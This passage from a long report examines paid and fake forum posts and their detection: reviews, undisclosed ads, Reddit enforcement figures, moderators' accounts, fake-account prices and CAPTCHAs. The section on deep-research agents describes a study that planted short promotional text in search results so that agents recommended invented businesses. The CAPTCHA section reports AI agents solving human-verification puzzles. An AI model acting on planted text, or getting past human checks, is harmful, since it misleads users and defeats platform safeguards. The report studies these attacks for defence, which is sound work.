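Vijeh estimated the share to expect by chance by leaving every brand mention in its thread and shuffling the authors' names among the mentions. Suppose a forum has ten brand mentions, four of them in buying threads, and one account wrote three of the ten, all in buying threads. Random shuffling would put all three of that account's mentions in buying threads only one time in 30. The method allows for some people mentioning brands more than others, and tests only where they mention them.

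The 49 accounts wrote 11.3% of the mentions, or about 166 of 1,471. After 1,000 shuffles, their expected share was 7.9%, or about 116 mentions. For one brand, the 5% of accounts wrote 31% of the mentions, compared with 8% expected by chance. An earlier attempt with 21,673 comments found almost no difference (7.6% against 7.1%) because the software had saved many threads before most of the recommendations appeared.

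The result shows that recommendations are concentrated, but this can happen without payment. A helpful member who mostly answers buying questions will name a brand in most comments. The scoring would class such members as brand-heavy, and the shuffling test would then find that brand-heavy accounts favour buying threads. Even if paid posts accounted for all 50 surplus mentions, the number expected by chance would still make up about 70% of the 49 accounts' mentions in buying threads.

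Vijeh also looked at the accounts' full Reddit histories. The accounts were typically 4.5 years old and had posted in 66 communities, much like a comparison group, whereas Vijeh had expected paid accounts to be new and to post about little except knives. These histories make throwaway accounts unlikely but don't rule out payment, since companies that sell Reddit comments advertise old accounts with established histories, and a company can also pay a long-standing member.

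Vijeh concludes that public data can show that recommendations are concentrated but not why. Vijeh did the analysis alone and drafted the article with AI before editing it. Anyone can recompute the buying-thread figures from the published data, but not the comparison of account histories, because Vijeh withheld the usernames.

### Watching sellers recruit reviewers

A fairer test of detection needs examples known to have been paid for. The marketing researchers He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, collected such examples from Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. They found about 23 active groups a day, with an average of 16,000 members each. Over nine months, their research assistants recorded roughly 1,500 products whose sellers were asking for reviews.

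A recruited reviewer buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets the price back through PayPal. About 15% of the products also came with a commission, which averaged $6.24. Sellers wanted reviewers in the United States who had written reviews before, and encouraged them to write long reviews with photos. Because the purchase is real, Amazon labels the review "Verified Purchase". A check for bots, sockpuppets or LLM text would not flag it.

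Amazon eventually deleted about half the reviews of these products, but took more than 100 days on average. The rise in a product's average rating lasted only two to four weeks, so the seller had usually benefited before Amazon deleted the reviews. After sellers stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star ratings increased, which suggests many customers felt misled.

In *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2024) then tested which evidence best identifies the sellers. They compared products whose sellers they had seen recruiting reviewers with 2,714 competing products. They linked two products whenever the same person had reviewed both, and trained random forests on this network and on other kinds of evidence.

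| Evidence | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of shared reviewers | 0.890 | 80% | 16% |
| Ratings, timing and other metadata | 0.874 | 75% | 14% |
| Words in the reviews | 0.857 | 56% | 7% |
| Images | 0.592 | 34% | 21% |
| Everything | 0.932 | 83% | 12% |

The network of products and reviewers helps detect bought reviews because sellers who buy them share a much smaller pool of reviewers than the millions of scattered customers who review ordinary products. A seller can ask for different wording but can't easily find reviewers no other seller has hired.

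The score for words may not contradict the argument that payment leaves no trace in text, because the model classified each product from all its reviews together and did not have to identify which reviewers were paid. It may also have learned what kinds of products tend to have bought reviews, since almost none of the sellers in the earlier study were well-known brands. Even with all the evidence, if one product in 20 had bought reviews, only about 27% of the flagged products would actually have them.

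He and colleagues also grouped 65,000 home and kitchen products without labels. Two of the 20 groups, with 3.4% of the products, contained about 70% of those their trained model identified as buyers. This overlap is weaker support than it seems, because the model relied heavily on the same network features that shaped the groups.

Outsiders can apply a similar approach to public reviews. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (2026) recovered 92.2% of a set of reviewers whom researchers had separately identified as recruited. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 belonged to products seen in recruitment groups, and the sellers behind some of the other 13 may have recruited elsewhere. Under this method, about one in eight verified five-star Amazon reviews from 2023 fit patterns typical of recruitment. That isn't a count of paid reviews, since honest customers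 also review products whose sellers buy fake ones.

Forums could look for the same kind of overlap. If an agency uses one pool of accounts for ten clients, those accounts may all praise the same mattress, headphones and dog food, which unrelated fans rarely do. Vijeh's test could miss such accounts because they might mention knives only occasionally. A search for shared clients would miss Dana, who has only one client.

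Records of payment sometimes come to light. FOX6's *Massive database of fake Amazon reviews exposed* describes a server with more than 13 million records, including messages between Amazon sellers and the customers who wrote fake reviews for them. The cybersecurity website SafetyDetectives found the server and estimated that more than 200,000 people might be involved.

### Paid editing on Wikipedia

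Wikipedia forbids editors to take money for promotional work without disclosing it. In 2015, volunteers on the English Wikipedia uncovered a group known as Orangemoody. *Wikipedia Blocks 381 User Accounts For Dishonest Editing* (Price, 2015) reports that the volunteers blocked 381 accounts and deleted 210 articles, most of them promotional pieces about businesses, businesspeople or artists. The group also threatened to have articles deleted if their subjects did not pay.

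Orangemoody was easier to expose than an ordinary paid writer. The group used many linked accounts, so investigators could look for sockpuppets, and the people it threatened had a reason to report it, whereas a satisfied client does not.

In 2020, French Wikipedia's editors got evidence another way, by posing as customers. The Signpost's *News and notes* (2020) reported that they shut down more than 200 accounts for undisclosed paid editing and believed that 80 of them belonged to several public relations firms. A firm that sells secret editing has to tell potential customers what it offers, and an investigator can pose as one. This exposes firms that advertise, but not an employee whose boss asks for a favourable edit.

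### Learning from disclosed advertisements

Some paid posts carry a label, such as #ad. Ershov, He and Seiler (2025) used these labeled posts in *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?* to estimate how many others should have had a label. They collected more than 100 million tweets from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned one of 268 brands. Only 773,393 were disclosed as sponsored.

The researchers trained a classifier to separate the disclosed advertisements from a sample of posts they took to be genuine. On held-out posts, it recognised 89.2% of the sponsored ones and wrongly flagged 8.2% of the genuine ones. It then classed 24% of the remaining unlabelled posts as sponsored.

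Some of that 24% must be false positives, so Ershov and colleagues corrected for the known error rates. The classifier would flag 8.2% of posts if none were sponsored and 89.2% if all were. The observed 24% is about a fifth of the way from 8.2% to 89.2%, so roughly a fifth of the posts were probably sponsored. That comes to about 19 million hidden advertisements, or 96% of all sponsored posts.

The correction works only if the error rates from the test also hold for the other posts. They may not, because the researchers chose "genuine" training posts that contained very conversational phrases, such as "laugh out loud". The researchers acknowledge that this tends to exaggerate the number of hidden advertisements. An unpaid customer excited about a discount may sound much more like an advertiser than the training posts did. The table recalculates the estimate for higher false-positive rates.

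| Genuine posts wrongly flagged | Hidden sponsored posts | Share of sponsored posts undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2% (measured) | About 19 million | 96% |
| 15% | About 12 million | 94% |
| 20% | About 5.6 million | 88% |
| 23% | About 1.5 million | 65% |

Fairly large errors would not overturn the conclusion that most sponsored posts lack a label, but they would substantially change the estimated number of hidden posts. Ershov and colleagues also tried a deliberately biased version, using random unlabelled posts as the genuine examples, and estimated that 82% of sponsored posts were undisclosed, which they consider a lower bound. That implies only about 3.5 million hidden posts. When they used ChatGPT to label the training posts instead, the estimate was 97%, but those labels were also based on language, with no information about who had been paid.

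The researchers had to assume that disclosed and undisclosed advertisements use similar language. This is plausible for influencers, because brands often specify the phrases, hashtags and links a post must include. But a company that pays for a forum comment usually doesn't want it to sound like an advertisement. A classifier trained on labelled advertisements would probably miss Dana and flag a fan who had shared a discount code.

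People can miss influencer advertisements too. Ershov and colleagues showed Twitter users sponsored posts with the disclosure labels removed, and 34% failed to identify them as sponsored.

### Posts written for chatbots

Marketers originally wanted forum posts because people searching Google often add "reddit" to find independent opinions. In 2024, 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* described ReplyGuy, a tool that looked for relevant conversations and used AI to post replies that mentioned the client's product. Its website advertised Reddit posts as an investment, since people would keep finding them for years. Reddit had already banned most of the accounts that ReplyGuy's creator showed as examples.

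By 2026, marketers were also writing for chatbots, a practice called *generative engine optimisation*. OpenAI and Google's parent company have deals to use Reddit's content, and their chatbots often cite it. According to The Star, one marketing agency told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of its Reddit posts within a day, though Reddit later removed some of them. Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that moderators of a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs had banned new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy because companies were planting posts for chatbots to find. The ban doesn't require moderators to tell who is being paid, but it also stops genuine members from discussing those subjects in new posts.

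Otterly.AI, which sells software for tracking chatbot citations, ran a test in which it created four Reddit communities, posted the same 60 topics in each, and used bots to vote and comment in some of them. *Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026) reports that after 60 days, the company's communities ranked sixth for citations in a comparison with 126 established ones. The article gives two different totals for these citations, 474 and 3,740, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

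Reddit banned all four communities around 22 June 2026, but chatbots kept citing the deleted threads, less and less often, until 8 August. A forum that removes a planted post may therefore still have little control over how long the post influences answers elsewhere. Readers of those answers are also less likely to notice a problem, because the answers usually leave out the author's history and the sceptical replies.

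On 8 August, Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations in the United States started to fall sharply, from 4.01% to 0.44% by Otterly.AI's count. Southern (2026) points out in *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained* that nobody has established why. The drop may be unrelated to planted posts, since Crowe (2026) found in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* that citations of major publishers also fell, by up to 90%.

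Companies still have an incentive to target forums despite the fall. Mohanadasan (2026), in *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name*, found that ChatGPT's use of Reddit depended on the question. In one case, ChatGPT searched a particular Reddit community and took six of its eight citations from there. A post in the right community could still be worth paying for if a company's customers ask that kind of question.

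### How much a planted post can change an answer

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured how altered user-generated content affects AI agents that search the web repeatedly and write a report. They gave three open systems 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and places to eat. Related questions often led the agents to the same few forum threads and videos, so one altered page could affect many answers.

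The researchers intercepted search results on their way to the agent and added about 13 words praising an invented product or business, without posting anything online. In one case, they added a sentence praising an imaginary restaurant to a result from a Reddit community about food in Austin, Texas. The agent then recommended the restaurant and cited the Reddit thread as its source.

Agents that received the altered result named the invented product in their reports 38% to 51% of the time, depending on the system. In one system, the altered page came up in 61% of runs, and the agent named the product in about half of those, or 31% of all runs. Agents often recommended a made-up roadside assistance company but seldom a made-up cryptocurrency. The rates were similar when agents read whole Reddit threads, in which the planted text was at most 4% of the words.

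These figures may not apply to current commercial chatbots. All three test systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, and newer models may be less likely to rely on planted text. The researchers couldn't intercept searches by commercial agents, so they only counted the sources those agents cited. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% in OpenAI's equivalent, which suggests that exposure varies widely. The experiment also assumed that the planted text would stay online, but moderators might remove it.

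Still, if one comment can affect many answers, a company can pay one real member to write it, without the repeated posts and votes that coordination detection relies on. Filtering the agents' sources is also difficult. Zhang and colleagues found that simple anomaly detectors did not reliably spot the planted text, and that removing all user-written pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse.

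### What the law requires

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects anyone who gets money or another reward for recommending a product to say so clearly if readers wouldn't expect the connection. Its endorsement guides, which explain how the FTC interprets the general ban on deceptive advertising, apply to a $20 forum comment as well as to a celebrity's post. Both the company and the person who posts can be liable.

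Enforcement has mostly reached prominent cases. The FTC relies mainly on complaints, so it is much less likely to hear about people with small audiences. Ershov and colleagues found that, up to the time of their study, the FTC had fined no influencers and only one brand, the tea company Teami, which paid $1 million. They estimate that the share of the average brand's sponsored posts that were undisclosed fell only from 98% to 94% between 2014 and 2021, as the FTC tightened its guidance.

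A separate FTC rule on fake reviews and testimonials took effect in October 2024. It bans reviews and testimonials attributed to people who don't exist, including those written by AI, and those by people who have never used the product. Businesses also may not pay for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative. Knowing violations can cost more than $50,000 each. In December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies that it thought might be breaking the rule.

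If Dana has never slept on the mattress, the company that pays for her recommendation is probably breaking this rule. If she owns one and likes it, a violation is less clear, because the ban on paying for positive reviews covers sites at least partly dedicated to reviews, which may not include an ordinary forum thread. She and the company would still have to disclose the payment under the older rules.

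British law deals with concealed payment more directly. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned both fake reviews and reviews that conceal a reward to their author. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. The European Union has banned companies from commissioning false consumer reviews or endorsements since May 2022, and its older rules forbid traders to pose as consumers. Compliance is poor there too. In a check of 576 influencers that Ershov and colleagues cite, the European Commission found that only 20% systematically disclosed their advertising.

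Unlike a detector, regulators can demand contracts and payment records, which could prove that the mattress company pays Dana even if nothing in her posts suggests it. But an investigator would first need a reason to request them, such as a complaint from a competitor or a tip from someone at the company.

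## What forums and their moderators report

Regulators usually need a tip before they can act, but a forum can search its own records for fake accounts every day. Reddit regularly publishes figures on the fake accounts it finds. Its volunteer moderators see much less data, and some have told researchers and journalists how they try to catch what the company misses.

### How Reddit enforces its rules

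Reddit starts checking accounts at sign-up to stop some spammers before they post. For those who get through, it uses LLMs to look for what it calls "highly subtle, coordinated patterns of fake behavior" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*). It may also ask an account that looks automated to verify that a human runs it. The company has published few details of how the LLMs work. In principle, an LLM could detect that ten differently worded posts make the same sales pitch, which a search for identical text would miss. But it would still have to distinguish a coordinated campaign from ten customers who like the product.

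In a 2024 filing with the state of California, Reddit said that its software automatically removes a flagged post if the confidence level is high enough, and otherwise passes it to the company's safety staff. Some violations lead to an immediate permanent ban. For others, a user may get a warning, then a three-day suspension, then a seven-day suspension, and then a ban. These steps give genuine members a chance to improve, but someone running several accounts can keep using the others in the meantime.

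Each community's moderators also set their own rules and remove posts that break them, often with AutoModerator or similar tools. Other users help by reporting and downvoting posts.

This arrangement depends on moderators having no stake in the posts they judge. Reddit's user agreement forbids them to accept payment from outsiders for moderation decisions. But a marketer can become a moderator by starting a new community. The head of one marketing agency told Bloomberg that this had helped some of her clients get cited by chatbots, according to The Star. Reddit removes communities as well as accounts, and spam was the reason for 76.7% of its community bans in the second half of 2025.

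### The published figures

In June 2026, Huffman announced that Reddit blocks up to 23 million views of spam and revokes nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day, according to PPC Land (2026). On 6 July, the company said its automated systems had caught about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first three months of the year. PPC Land also lists an announcement that spring that Reddit was removing 100,000 automated accounts a day.

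Reddit's announcement of its transparency report for July to December 2025 gives totals for the whole site.

| Posts and comments | Number |
|---|---|
| Created | 2.2 billion |
| Removed by moderators or admins, or deleted by their authors | 154,198,211 |
| Removed by moderators | More than 81 million |
| Removed by moderators' automated tools | About 56 million |

Moderators removed about 25 million posts and comments by hand, or nearly 140,000 a day. Many of these were not spam, because moderators also remove posts that are off topic or badly formatted. Spam accounted for 54% of the admins' removals, which include private messages.

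The 2.2 billion posts and comments average about 12 million a day. If people posted at the same rate in early 2026, the 25,000 pieces of spam that Reddit caught each day were about one in 480 posts and comments.

The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. Besides the moderators' removals, about 73 million posts and comments disappeared during the half-year, and the announcement doesn't separate those removed by admins from those deleted by their authors. If admins had removed them all, and 54% were spam, Reddit would have caught more than 200,000 pieces of spam a day, over eight times the 25,000 a day reported for early 2026. Authors may have deleted most of the 73 million, or the 25,000 may cover only what certain systems caught.

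Press reports agree that Reddit claimed a 20% fall in users' exposure to spam, but they disagree about the period. Hutchinson and The Star compare it with a year earlier, while Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* compares it with the previous three months. The annual comparison seems more likely, because two reports give it and The Star specifies the same quarter of the previous year. The difference is large, since a 20% fall every quarter would compound to about 59% in a year.

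### What the figures leave out

A rise in the number of spam posts a forum catches can mean more spam or better detection, and nobody can tell which without knowing how many posts the forum missed. For example, a forum that catches 50 spam posts one month and 75 the next may have caught half of 100 posts and then half of 150, or the total may have stayed at 100 while the share it caught rose from half to three-quarters.

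Journalists interpreted Reddit's July announcement differently. Hutchinson took the 23 million views as a sign that inauthentic activity had increased significantly. The Star reported that Reddit attributed the growth in detected spam to better tools rather than to a meaningful increase in spam. Reddit has more data than anyone else, but even Reddit can't directly count the spam it misses. It also has a commercial interest in whether spam is seen to be increasing, because it sells advertising partly on the claim that its users are genuine, as PPC Land points out.

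The figure of 23 million views is partly an estimate, because when Reddit removes a post before anyone sees it, the company has to estimate how many people would have seen it. If the 23 million views and the 25,000 posts refer to the same spam, the posts would average 920 views each.

A reported fall in exposure to spam has a similar weakness, because Reddit can count only the spam it eventually recognises. Suppose users saw 100 spam posts last year that Reddit later identified and 50 that it never did. If they saw 80 identified and 120 unidentified posts this year, measured exposure would have fallen by 20%, while real exposure would have risen by a third. This could easily happen if spammers switched from obvious advertisements to LLM-written anecdotes.

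Reddit also reports that, of the flagged posts and comments its admins reviewed, its systems found 86.4% before users had to report them. The percentage leaves out fake posts that neither users nor the software flagged, so it doesn't measure recall.

Counts of removed accounts overstate the number of people behind them. If a spammer uses a script to open 1,000 accounts and all of them are removed, the total rises by 1,000. Reddit's rules now explicitly forbid opening accounts this way, although they allow a single automated account with an "App" label.

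These figures don't show how often Reddit punishes genuine users by mistake. If 1% of the 100,000 accounts it removes each day belonged to genuine users, it would be shutting out 1,000 people a day. Mistakes at sign-up are especially hard to find because the account has no posts to check the decision against. Successful appeals would reveal some of them, but a newcomer may give up instead of appealing.

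The announcements also don't separate sockpuppets, bots and undisclosed paid content, so accounts like the Zurich ones may appear in them simply as spam.

Comparisons over time also need care. Reddit's moderators and admins removed more than 158 million pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 154 million in the second, according to TorrentFreak. The small fall could reflect less rule-breaking, weaker enforcement or a difference in what each total includes. In Google's public log of such problems, *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, the company says it revised its count of removed comments for part of 2023 after finding bugs in its reporting system. It also says that stricter rules on gambling content in 2025 slightly raised the share of views going to videos that break its rules. That share can rise without any change in what people upload or watch.

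A forum could estimate how much spam it misses by having staff inspect a random sample of the posts that remain visible. If one in 500 were spam, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 20, enough for a rough estimate. But staff would count only the spam they could recognise, which probably excludes paid recommendations like Dana's.

Outside estimates don't fill the gap. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites a study that ran a detector on 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 and estimated that about 2.5% were AI-generated. As with the Naver comments, false positives alone could produce a figure that low, and AI-written posts don't necessarily come from deceptive accounts.

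### What moderators see

In the summer of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) interviewed fifteen Reddit moderators for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*. Together they moderated more than 100 communities, the largest with 32 million members. A moderator of r/news, whose words gave the paper its title, could remove the obvious AI content but suspected that much more was getting through.

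Twelve of the fifteen moderators looked for telltale wording or structure. Six considered an account's history, such as a sudden change in writing style. Moderators of r/changemyview, for example, noticed users whose posts read very differently from their replies to other people. Some relied on knowing how their community's members usually write, or knowing the subject well enough to spot nonsense.

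Most moderators also used technical tools, though they considered these unreliable. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts, where people share short fiction, found that one detector flagged every poem as AI. Moderators at r/changemyview used a detector as only one of several checks and always tried to talk to the user. A conversation gives a genuine writer a chance to explain, but takes far longer than running a detector. When a network of bots targeted r/AskHistorians with AI-written posts, its moderators could not remove the posts fast enough.

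In the worst attacks, moderators could get help from Reddit's admins, whose tools the r/news moderator described as much more sophisticated. But moderators first have to notice that something is wrong, and they often depend on ordinary members for that. Seven of the fifteen moderators said members helped enforce the rules.

But eight moderators worried about growing distrust among members, including false accusations against genuine users. A moderator of a political community said the possibility of AI content encouraged people to accuse one another of using AI, which broke the community's civility rules.

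Lloyd and colleagues mostly approached large communities that already had rules on AI, so their sample probably overrepresents moderators who saw a problem. They also did not test whether the moderators' clues worked. Experiments with human judges give reason to doubt that they do, although experienced moderators may do better in communities they know well.

The moderators expected their methods to work less well as AI improved. Elmas cites 2025 research that found moderators still often lacked reliable automated tools and relied on rules of thumb and laborious review. Reddit has made detection harder by letting users hide their past posts, and PPC Land reported in August 2025 that moderators had seen bot farms use the feature to avoid detection. The 28-day window gives moderators some access to hidden histories, but it doesn't help the members who might alert them.

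More recent complaints concern marketing. In Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search*, moderators describe vague but engaging questions that attract many replies, some of which mention a brand. The question may break no rules, and each reply can look like an honest answer. Removing the posts may not discourage the companies. The agency head who spoke to Bloomberg said her firm keeps posting new content so that chatbots have something to cite when Reddit takes the old posts down.

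### Rules on AI text

Lloyd and colleagues found in 2023 that, among 800 of Reddit's most popular communities, 20% had rules on the use of AI. Settling on a rule can be hard. Members of r/museum, a community about art, objected to AI content, so the moderators banned it completely for a while. When the moderators gradually allowed some back in, members protested again.

To enforce a ban, moderators have to recognise the content it covers. A moderator of r/museum explained that art history has an established canon, so a 16th-century French painter nobody had heard of would arouse suspicion. This check works when an LLM invents an artist, but it would miss an accurate LLM-written paragraph about a famous one.

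Several moderators told Lloyd and colleagues that they saw less AI content after banning it. The bans may have worked, or people may have learned to hide their use of AI, and the interviews don't show which. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive pointed out that a rule may stop some ordinary users, but bots don't read rules. A ban on AI text is therefore likely to affect Marta more than a puppetmaster. If she obeys it, she may post less often or in weaker English, and if she ignores it, moderators may remove posts that express her own views.

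Some older rules now have the opposite of their intended effect. r/changemyview required posts to be at least 500 characters long to encourage effort. When moderators accused one user of posting AI text, the user replied that they had ChatGPT write the post to meet that requirement.

### Sign-up forms on a small server

Small forums often check people before letting them in. Kyle Kingsbury, who has moderated online communities since about 2004, helps run a Mastodon server for about 600 gay and queer people interested in leather and kink. Applicants write a sentence or two about themselves and their connection to the community. In *The future of forums is lies, I guess* (2025), Kingsbury says that this form had let in only a handful of spam accounts in almost six years.

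Then an applicant wrote a polite paragraph that mentioned consent and several specific interests. It sounded slightly like an LLM, but so did some applications from real people, and Kingsbury approved it. Within hours, the account posted an ad for a market-research report on graphene batteries.

Accounts with the same name had applied to other Mastodon servers, including one with only seven users, and each application was tailored to the community. Kingsbury suspects that the research company or a contractor was using an LLM to study each server and write a suitable application. Paying a person to do this would hardly have been worthwhile for such small audiences.

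Kingsbury's team runs its own server, so it could see visitors' IP addresses, which Reddit's moderators can't. The suspicious accounts used Indian addresses, and few of the server's members live in India, but blocking the whole country would also have excluded genuine applicants there. Coordination was harder to see from a single server, since each might receive only one of the applications. The administrators discovered the pattern by talking to one another. It was easy to spot because the accounts shared a name and linked to the same website, both of which a more careful operator would have varied.

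An applicant who sounds like an LLM may be a real person. Suppose 20 of 100 applications came from bots, and Kingsbury's team were as accurate as the people who judged LinkedIn posts in the experiment by Joos and colleagues. The team would then stop about nine bots and turn away about 18 real people. These numbers are only a rough guide, because a short application may be easier or harder to judge than a LinkedIn post. But each wrong rejection can keep someone out of a community that is hard to find elsewhere, and the moderators will probably never learn of the mistake.

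Waiting to see what an account posts would avoid some of these errors, but only if the spam is obvious. Kingsbury expects future bots to build up believable personalities first, mixing personal posts with recommendations. A member who posts about both kink and battery chemistry could be one of those bots or a person interested in both.

Even unsuccessful spam takes up moderators' time. In another post on the aphyr blog, Kingsbury describes LLM-written comments that respond plausibly to an article or photograph before adding a link. Kingsbury now has more spam to read, and each message takes longer to check. If the number of messages doubles and each takes three times as long, the work increases sixfold, and a volunteer cannot easily hire help.

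The newsletter fediversereport wrote that AI bots were overwhelming the application process across the fediverse, the network of independently run servers that includes Mastodon. Kingsbury thinks that forums like this one may become impossible to run within perhaps five or ten years. That is one moderator's forecast, and spammers may decide that such small audiences aren't worth targeting, though Kingsbury's experience with small mail servers and websites suggests they won't.

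Kingsbury considered admitting only people who had met a moderator in person. That would stop remote spammers, but it would also exclude people who live far away or who can't safely be open about their sexuality, some of whom need the community most.

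## What fake accounts cost, and whether proof of personhood would help

A forum that can't identify every fake account can still try to make them too expensive to be worthwhile. Sellers openly advertise accounts, comments and votes, and their prices are evidence of how well detection works. Suppose a seller spends 10 cents opening each account, and the platform bans half of them before a customer can use them. The seller then has to charge at least 20 cents per working account to break even. If the platform bans 99%, the price has to be at least $10. When usable accounts sell for a few cents, the platform is probably banning few accounts before customers can use them.

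### The price of a verified account

Many platforms text a code to each new user's phone. Businesses called SIM farms get around this check by keeping thousands of phone numbers and selling the codes they receive. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks these sales for more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price of one verification varied widely by country.

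| Country of the phone number | Average price |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

Fake accounts registered with Japanese or Australian phone numbers are expensive because SIM cards cost more in those countries and buyers need photo ID. But someone can register a Facebook account with a Russian number and use it to post about American elections, so high prices in one country do little to protect its users.

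The price of a phone number is only part of the cost of a fake account, because some numbers fail verification. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If buyers had to pay for failures, a 10-cent number from the first seller would cost 48 cents per verified account. Forums that ask only for an email address don't impose even this cost.

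Prices also differ by platform, from an average of $0.10 on X to $1.02 on WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, told The Jerusalem Post that stricter vetting might explain why messaging apps cost more. Demand also affects prices. In the 30 days before national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, both of which let other users see which country a number comes from. Facebook and Instagram prices showed no link to elections.

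A test by the NATO centre in Riga allows prices and enforcement to be compared. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) bought fake engagement on seven platforms in late 2025. They identified 30,011 accounts that had delivered it and checked five weeks later how many were gone.

| Platform | Price of a fake account, in euro cents | Accounts removed |
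|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% |

VKontakte, a Russian social network, fits the theory that good detection makes fake accounts expensive, but X does not. Fake accounts on X were among the cheapest even though it removed most of them. One explanation is that accounts on X are easy to open but don't last, so a seller who promises 100 followers has to keep replacing them. Consistent with this, a standard package of engagement cost more on X than on any other platform. The price of a finished service may therefore be a better indicator than the price of a new account of how well a platform detects fake accounts.

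The average removal rate across the seven platforms was 50.4%, up from 13% across the six tested in 2024. Yet the whole order of fake engagement on ordinary posts cost only €252.

### What sellers charge on Reddit

The NATO test didn't include Reddit, and the Cambridge index covers the price of phone verifications, not of finished accounts, comments or votes. The best available evidence for those prices is what sellers advertise. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) lists several advertised prices from 2 November 2026, and Vijeh found another seller's prices in September.

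| Advertised product | Price |
|---|---|
| One upvote | $0.02 |
| New account | $0.09 |
| Account registered in 2022 | $0.56 |
| Comment from an "aged" account, cheapest seller | $0.20 |
| Comment from an "aged" account, seller found by Vijeh | $9.99, or $7.00 each for 100 |
| Post from an account with more than 500 karma | $15 |

These are sellers' claims and don't show whether the comments arrive or how long they stay up. The two comment prices differ by a factor of 35 to 50. The more expensive seller may write better comments, use accounts that last longer, or simply charge more to customers who don't shop around.

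### What a small campaign would cost

Suppose a mattress company wants 50 recommendations on Reddit, each from a different account and each with 20 bought upvotes. It buys accounts registered in 2022 at the advertised price and pays someone $2.50 per account to build a believable history. If Reddit bans 62% of the accounts before they can post a recommendation, the same share as in the Zurich experiment, the company needs 132 accounts to end up with 50.

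| Scenario | Accounts bought | Accounts | Preparation | Upvotes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 132 | $73 | $330 | $20 | $423 |
| Accounts cost ten times as much | 132 | $733 | $330 | $20 | $1,083 |
| Reddit bans 90% | 500 | $278 | $1,250 | $20 | $1,548 |
| Both | 500 | $2,775 | $1,250 | $20 | $4,045 |

The higher ban rate adds more to the company's costs than a tenfold rise in the account price does, because each ban also wastes the money spent preparing the account. But LLMs can make that preparation cheaper. If software could prepare an account for 10 cents, the campaign would cost $348 even with a 90% ban rate, which is less than in the starting scenario.

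Whether these costs deter the company depends on what it earns. If it makes $200 on each mattress, three extra sales pay for the cheapest version with human preparation and 21 pay for the most expensive. The company could instead pay 50 people like Dana $20 each for a post. That would cost $1,000, and Reddit would have little reason to ban any of them. Better detection of sockpuppets could therefore push some companies towards undisclosed paid content. Price matters even less to someone like Greg, who needs only one extra account.

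### Why CAPTCHAs no longer keep software out

A forum could make new accounts harder to create by using a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as picking out the photographs that contain a bus. This worked reasonably well until recently. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), people solved 93.3% of puzzles and every AI agent tested did much worse. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (February 2026) called existing defences "merely speed bumps" for capable agents and proposed 27 new kinds of puzzle.

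In September, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) reported in *Robot Visions* that free AI models on an ordinary laptop had passed 92.6% of 500 sessions with Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely used visual CAPTCHA. People solved the puzzles in *Open CaptchaWorld* about as often, though those puzzles were different. Google's system also checks a visitor's browser and history, and shows image puzzles mainly to visitors it flags as suspicious, so the puzzles are least effective against the visitors they are meant to stop.

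CAPTCHAs can block more AI agents if they also check how a visitor solves the puzzle. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI models on ten types of CAPTCHA. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 90% correct. When the researchers also required a plausible record of clicks and drags on eight of the types, Claude's success rate on those eight fell from 88% to 24%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with this requirement, at 45%. Song and colleagues conclude that agents can't yet reliably stand in for people at these checks.

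Forums can't rely on that gap for long, because AI companies have released stronger models since. A site also has to allow several attempts, because people make mistakes. If the attempts were independent, a program with a 45% success rate would get through within three tries 83% of the time. Even a puzzle that no software could solve would show only that a human was present when it was solved. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues automatically opened accounts on X and Instagram, they got past the CAPTCHAs with a commercial solving service, and such services can hire people to solve them.

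### Reddit's labels and human checks

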